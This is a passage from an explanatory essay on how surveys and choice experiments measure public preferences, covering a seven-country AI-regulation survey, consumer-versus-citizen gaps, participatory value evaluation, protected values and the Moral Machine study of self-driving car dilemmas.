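| India | Safety, weakly | No significant preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No significant preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

Lundgren and Tallberg say that China's approach diverges from citizens' preferences on the level of regulation. This is true of the pooled sample, which gives each of the seven countries about the same weight regardless of population. But Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and their government answers to them rather than to a seven-country average. On this attribute, China's policy matches opinion among Chinese respondents.

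The case against American policy is stronger. If that policy does favour innovation and leave much of the work to firms, it differs from American respondents' choices on two of the three attributes. Respondents had no clear view on the third.

The samples also came from online panels, which in some countries included few people with little education. The researchers corrected for this with weights, but a few people in India counted more than 17 times as much as the average respondent. The weighted results for India are only about as precise as those from a survey of 300 people, although more than 2,000 took part.

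#### What the proposals left out

Each proposal's objective was either "people's safety" or "technological innovation", with no amounts attached, so respondents did not know how many accidents a proposal would prevent, how much it would reduce growth, or what it would cost them. Each set of tasks began with a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks, which helped people understand what was at stake but did not tell them what each proposal would achieve.

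The answers therefore have the same weakness as importance ratings. Without levels of harm and cost, nobody can calculate how much innovation respondents would give up for safety, or where they would want a government to stop.

The forced choices also cannot show that people reject the less popular approach, because someone can prefer rules that emphasise safety and still support rules that emphasise innovation. In the separate ratings, even the less preferred levels averaged above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

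Finally, respondents never judged the actual policies. Lundgren and Tallberg matched the European, American and Chinese approaches to combinations of the three attributes, then compared predicted support for those combinations. They had not planned this analysis before collecting the data, and they describe it as exploratory. Real regulation can promote safety in one area and innovation in another, and two laws with the same three labels can affect people very differently.

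The survey is good evidence that safety is the more popular aim in most of the seven countries when nothing else is at stake. It supports only the weaker claim about misalignment, that American policy seems to emphasise different aims from those American respondents chose. To test the stronger claim, researchers could describe specific rules with their expected effects and costs, and include each country's current policy as a status quo option.

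## Whether choices between options reveal values

Residents may choose plan B, the lenient zone with an exemption for low-income drivers, for different reasons. One drives an old van and wants the exemption. Another picks B because it is cheaper, unaware that plan A would do more for their weak lungs. A third never drives but thinks it wrong to charge poor people for getting to work. A fourth dislikes both plans but accepts B as a fair compromise. The survey records the same answer for all of them, so the council cannot tell from the choice alone whether it shows what people want, what would make their lives better, what they think is right or what they would accept as fair.

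### When a preference is evidence of welfare

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks one option above another without implying that either is good. It is total because it covers everything the person considers relevant, including money, comfort, other people and moral principles. By this definition, all four residents prefer plan B.

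In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, Hausman (2012) mostly defends the way economists use preferences to explain and predict behaviour. But he rejects defining preferences by choices or by self-interest, and he denies that satisfying people's preferences is the same as making them better off. Angner (2018) objects in *What Preferences Really Are* that economics does not need an explicit definition of preference. Hausman (2024) defends his account in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*. Whoever is right, researchers need a further argument to treat a coefficient estimated from choices as a measure of welfare.

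Hausman treats preferences as evidence of welfare. They are good evidence when people choose for their own benefit and judge that benefit well, as when patients choose between side effects they have already experienced.

False beliefs weaken the inference from choices to values. A resident who thinks that exhaust fumes harm only people with asthma might pay €10 a year to avoid 200 hospital admissions, and €40 after learning that the fumes harm other people too. The €10 understates how much cleaner air would benefit that resident.

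People's preferences can also adapt to hardship. Someone who has lived beside a ring road for thirty years may no longer expect clean air or think of paying for it, so their low willingness to pay may result from the hardship that the policy is meant to relieve. Jon Elster and Amartya Sen wrote about such *adaptive preferences* in the 1980s. But outsiders can easily misjudge whether a preference is adaptive. Patients who rate life with their illness more highly than healthy people do may know more about it.

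Concern for others creates a problem even when the person is well informed. Suppose a resident who never drives would pay €30 a year for the exemption. A cost-benefit analysis would record a €30 benefit to that resident, who would actually be giving up money for a principle. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Price, Principle and the Environment*, says welfare economics "transmutes principle to personal profit" in this way.

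### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff, best known for *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), observed that people may favour strict air-quality rules in petrochemical plants and then undermine that cause by buying the cheapest products. He concluded that people have interests as consumers and convictions as citizens, and that the two often conflict within one person. According to O'Neill's review of the book, Sagoff accused cost-benefit analysis of a category mistake because it measures both interests and convictions by willingness to pay. Wants and convictions both vary in strength, but a conviction about what the community should do can also be right or wrong, and others can argue against it, so willingness to pay seems a poor way to judge it.

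The economist Raymond Kopp replied that preferences can cover features of society that people care about for ethical reasons. Resources' *Environmental economics not dead but thriving* summarises his argument. Hausman's definition supports Kopp on this point, since it treats preferences as a total ranking, which includes moral considerations. But the more considerations a ranking includes, the less safely an analyst can assume that satisfying it makes the person better off.

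Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, accepts many of Sagoff's arguments against cost-benefit analysis but disagrees with him about where the conflict lies. Keat places it between two values a culture shares, protecting nature and pursuing consumption. Someone who buys a cheap flight to visit a grandchild is also acting on a value, so a council should not assume that people are selfish when they buy and principled when they vote.

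A difference between what people buy and how they vote also doesn't prove that they have two rankings. If 250,000 households each spend €60 a year, the strict zone avoids 300 admissions. If only one household spent €60, it would avoid about a thousandth of an admission. A household can therefore refuse to spend the money alone and still vote for a rule that binds everyone, without contradicting itself.

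#### Eggs

In 2008 about 64% of Californian voters backed a ban on caging hens, although most eggs sold in the state came from caged hens. Some of those voters, such as vegans, may never have bought eggs. Paul, Lusk and colleagues therefore compared each person's purchase with their own vote, using real food and real money (*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, 2019).

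Participants could buy a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper one made with caged eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted, in groups of roughly five or fifty, on whether to ban the caged-egg cookie, and chose again from the remaining options. In the control condition, about 80% of those who had first chosen the caged-egg cookie voted to ban it.

In *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, Lusk describes the team's tests of several explanations for the gap between votes and purchases. Some buyers apparently had not realised which eggs they were buying. Yet even with clear labels, the share who voted for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points above the share of purchases that were cage-free. If people vote for bans because a ban binds everyone, the gap should grow with the size of the group, but it was larger in the small groups. This counts against that explanation,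 although fifty people in a laboratory are very different from an electorate.

After a ban, 22% to 43% of those who had bought cookies bought nothing, depending on the condition. A council could likewise win a vote for a strict zone and then find that residents shop in the next town.

#### Roads

The Dutch researchers Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee ran five choice experiments on travel time and safety for *Do individuals have different preferences as consumer and citizen?* (2017). People gave safety substantially more weight when they chose as citizens than when they chose a route for themselves.

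In four experiments for *The consumer-citizen duality*, Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee had the same respondents choose as both consumers and citizens and explain their answers. Some explanations concerned beliefs about risk. Drivers thought their own risk was below average, or that they could control it. In other explanations, respondents said the government has a duty of care, or that it should make roads safe so that drivers can take the fastest route without worrying.

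These explanations have different consequences for policy. If drivers underestimate their risk, their private choices are poor evidence even of their own welfare. If they want the government to handle safety so that they don't have to, their two answers are consistent, and the answer they give as citizens is the relevant one for a road-building programme.

The citizen role does not always favour caution. Mouter and Chorus (2016), in *Value of time*, asked about time savings, such as 11 minutes per trip for €0.60. Each participant saw one of eight wordings, which ranged from paying for a faster route out of one's own pocket to spending taxes already collected on a wider road. Between groups, people valued time more when the government provided it. Alphonce, Alfnes and Sharma (2014), in *Consumer vs. citizen willingness to pay for restaurant food safety*, also compared separate groups and found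 that people would pay more for safer restaurant food as voters than as customers.

### Spending the public budget

In *participatory value evaluation* (PVE), respondents take the role of the government. They see a list of projects with their costs and effects, and choose a set that fits within a public budget. They can also carry money over to the following year. In a flexible version, they can raise or lower taxes.

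*An introduction to Participatory Value Evaluation* (Mouter, Koster and Dekker, 2019) describes the method's first application, for the Dutch infrastructure ministry, which asked 2,900 people how to spend €700 million. At four places along the river Waal, they chose between strengthening the dikes and a more expensive project that also gave the river room to flood safely. Both options gave the same protection, but the second was better for wildlife and recreation. Respondents could spend the remaining money on six other projects, including two roads. About 20% delegated the decision, for example to an expert. Among the rest, a majority chose the more expensive project at all four places, and people living near the river differed little from the whole sample.

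Analysts then fit a model of how the projects' effects influenced these choices. *A micro-econometric framework for Participatory Value Evaluation* (Dekker, Koster and Mouter, 2024) sets out the statistics. Everyone's preferences get the same weight, whatever their income. The method also accommodates people who would refuse to pay in an ordinary survey because they think existing taxes should cover the cost.

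Mouter, Koster and Dekker (2021), in *Contrasting the recommendations of participatory value evaluation and cost-benefit analysis*, applied both methods to 16 transport projects around Amsterdam. The projects would have cost €386.5 million, and 2,498 respondents had €100 million to spend. These are some of the results:

| Project | Rank in cost-benefit analysis | Rank in PVE | Probability that it beats saving the money |
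|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway flyover | 1 | 13 | 41% |
| Faster road link in Zaandam | 3 | 15 | 35% |
| Car tunnel for safety at the Vondelpark | 6 | 1 | 56% |
| Pedestrian tunnel in Ilpendam | 7 | 2 | 55% |
| Traffic lessons for children | 8 | 3 | 54% |
| New bus link to IJburg | 16 | 16 | 31% |

Many of the probabilities are close to 50%, so the exact PVE ranking is uncertain. But the car projects clearly fell because travel time savings were worth much less in the PVE. Saving travellers a million minutes per working day was worth as much as preventing almost 14 deaths in the cost-benefit analysis, compared with about a third of one death in the PVE, where the estimate did not differ significantly from zero. The two methods gave similar estimates of how many severe injuries were as bad as one death (8.7 and 8.3).

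Citizens may think the government should care much less about travel time than drivers do. They may also have picked projects labelled "safety" without looking closely at how many minutes each would save. Varying the minutes would show whether this happened. Mouter and colleagues take no position on which method is better.

### Refusing to trade

Some people reject a trade-off. In a survey summarised in Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?*, residents of three American states said how much cheaper eggs would have to become before they would vote to lift a ban on cages. Some would not vote to lift it for any saving.

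In 1997 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca coined the term *protected values* for values that people refuse to trade against others, especially money. People who hold such values tend to see them as moral obligations, to get angry when someone suggests a trade, and to object to a small violation as much as to a large one. Philip Tetlock studied how people react to others who consider such *taboo trade-offs*. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a child's life and saving the hospital money. They thought worse of an administrator who deliberated for a long time, even one who finally saved the child. When the choice was between the lives of two children, a *tragic* trade-off, participants thought better of an administrator who deliberated for a long time.

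An additive utility function cannot describe a protected value, because it allows a large enough gain in one attribute to make up for any loss in another. Suppose the city enforces its zone with cameras and asks whether the police may use the recordings. For 30% of residents, no saving could justify that. The other 70% do not mind either way and choose by cost, with the usual weight of 0.02 per euro. The city asks about savings of €40 and €80 and fits a logit model to the answers:

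| Yearly saving if the police get access | Share who would accept | Logit model |
|---|---|---|
| €40 | 48% | 48% |
| €80 | 58% | 58% |
| €200 | 69% | 82% |

The model perfectly fits support at the two savings in the survey. It implies that residents would accept police access for about €47 a year, although that is not the actual price of anyone in the city. It also predicts that support will keep rising with the saving, although support can never exceed 70%.

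These refusals look just like the answers of someone who decides on a single attribute to save effort. To separate the two, the city could change the survey:

| Change | Someone using a short cut | Someone with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer attributes per plan | May start to weigh the saving | Still refuses |
| A much larger saving | Probably accepts at some point | Still refuses |
| Police see one recording a year | Probably stops objecting | Still refuses |
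| Access would save lives instead of money | Probably weighs the lives | May accept, if only money is taboo |

The city could also ask whether police access would be wrong even if everybody else agreed to it. No single test is decisive, since residents lose no money by refusing an imaginary €1,000. In experiments published in 2000, Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people often relaxed their protected values when the harm was small or unlikely enough. Some apparent principles are therefore strong preferences that people state as absolutes. Whatever the tests show, the city should report how many residents refuse every trade and exclude those residents from the average willingness to pay.

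### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest conjoint experiment on moral questions. Visitors to the study's website chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable accident involving a self-driving car. Each outcome killed one group of one to five characters and spared another.

Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and two each tested species, number of characters, age, gender, fitness and social status. The website also randomised whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside it, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The nine attributes produced about 26 million possible dilemmas. The researchers collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

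The largest AMCEs were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The effect for age was 49 percentage points. Because those dilemmas set younger characters against older ones, this means visitors spared the young about three times out of four. They also tended to spare women, fit people and people of high status.

Awad and colleagues then sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their AMCEs. The preference for the young was weaker in an Eastern cluster, which included Japan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a Southern one, which included much of Latin America. The visitors had chosen to take part, so they may not have represented their countries. The dilemmas also left out any uncertainty about who everyone was and who would die.

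The preference for sparing the young conflicted with the advice of a German government commission, which had said in 2017 that self-driving cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues did not argue that governments must follow public opinion, but they warned of a backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child. Germany nevertheless put the commission's principle into law in 2021.

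#### A third option

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine could not detect a wish for equality, because every answer favoured one group. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed, one attribute at a time. A random half had to favour one group, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally. When forced to choose, 87.7% would save women over men, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it.

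In their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not. A car that treats everyone equally could also be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection in a second study, where the third option was a car that decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted it to ignore social status. On the question about obeying the law, 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed it. In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considered personal features.

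In Awad and colleagues' study, 585,531 visitors also used sliders after the dilemmas to show how much each attribute should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most of the strong preferences from the dilemmas appeared again, including the one for the young. For gender and fitness, the most common answer was equal treatment. The sliders clearly contradicted the dilemmas only on social status, where people's earlier choices had favoured those of high status. This agreement supports the original results less than it seems to, because each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's own earlier choices.

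The wording explains some of the disagreement, but the two methods also measure different things. A visitor who would save the child if one of two people had to die may still think that no manufacturer should program a car to look for children. The forced choices are good evidence that age influences people's judgments about particular accidents. Bigman and Gray's questions are better evidence of the rules people would accept, at least for gender and status, while the evidence on age remains mixed.

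### From "most people prefer it" to "it should be done"

A survey can establish that most residents prefer a plan. The conclusion that the council should adopt it also requires a premise about why preferences matter, and political philosophers disagree about that premise.

On a democratic view, people are entitled to an equal say in the rules that bind them, whether or not those rules benefit them. Mouter similarly argues in *Participatory Value Evaluation* that democracy requires involving citizens in decisions that significantly affect them. But a survey lacks much of what gives a vote its authority. The researcher chose the options, nobody campaigned for or against them, and voters cannot remove the respondents from office. A clear majority in a survey is a reason to put a plan before the council, and to expect an explanation if the council rejects it. Answers given after public discussion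 would have more authority. There may also be no single majority to follow, as Arrow's theorem implies.

On a welfare-based view, preferences matter as evidence of what is good for people, so a majority can be outweighed. If 60% of residents would gain €5 each from dropping the exemption and 40% would lose €30 each, the council should keep the exemption, provided a euro matters about equally to both groups. The economist John Harsanyi proposed that people should judge policies as if they had an equal chance of being any member of society. Mouter and colleagues deliberately let PVE respondents take any perspective they like. For the self-driving car, a welfare-based argument could favour children because they have more years to lose, but it offers little support for favouring executives over homeless people. Public opinion would still matter indirectly, because if self-driving cars prevent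 accidents, a rule that puts buyers off could lead to more deaths.

On a rights-based view, majorities may choose only among policies that respect everyone's rights. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin was especially wary of counting preferences about how other people should be treated. Bigman and Gray make the related point that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but hardly anyone would have wanted cars to act on it. Defenders of the rights-based view still have to show which distinctions violate a right, and they cannot do that with a survey. Any right to equal treatment would hold even if 97.9% of respondents had voted the other way.
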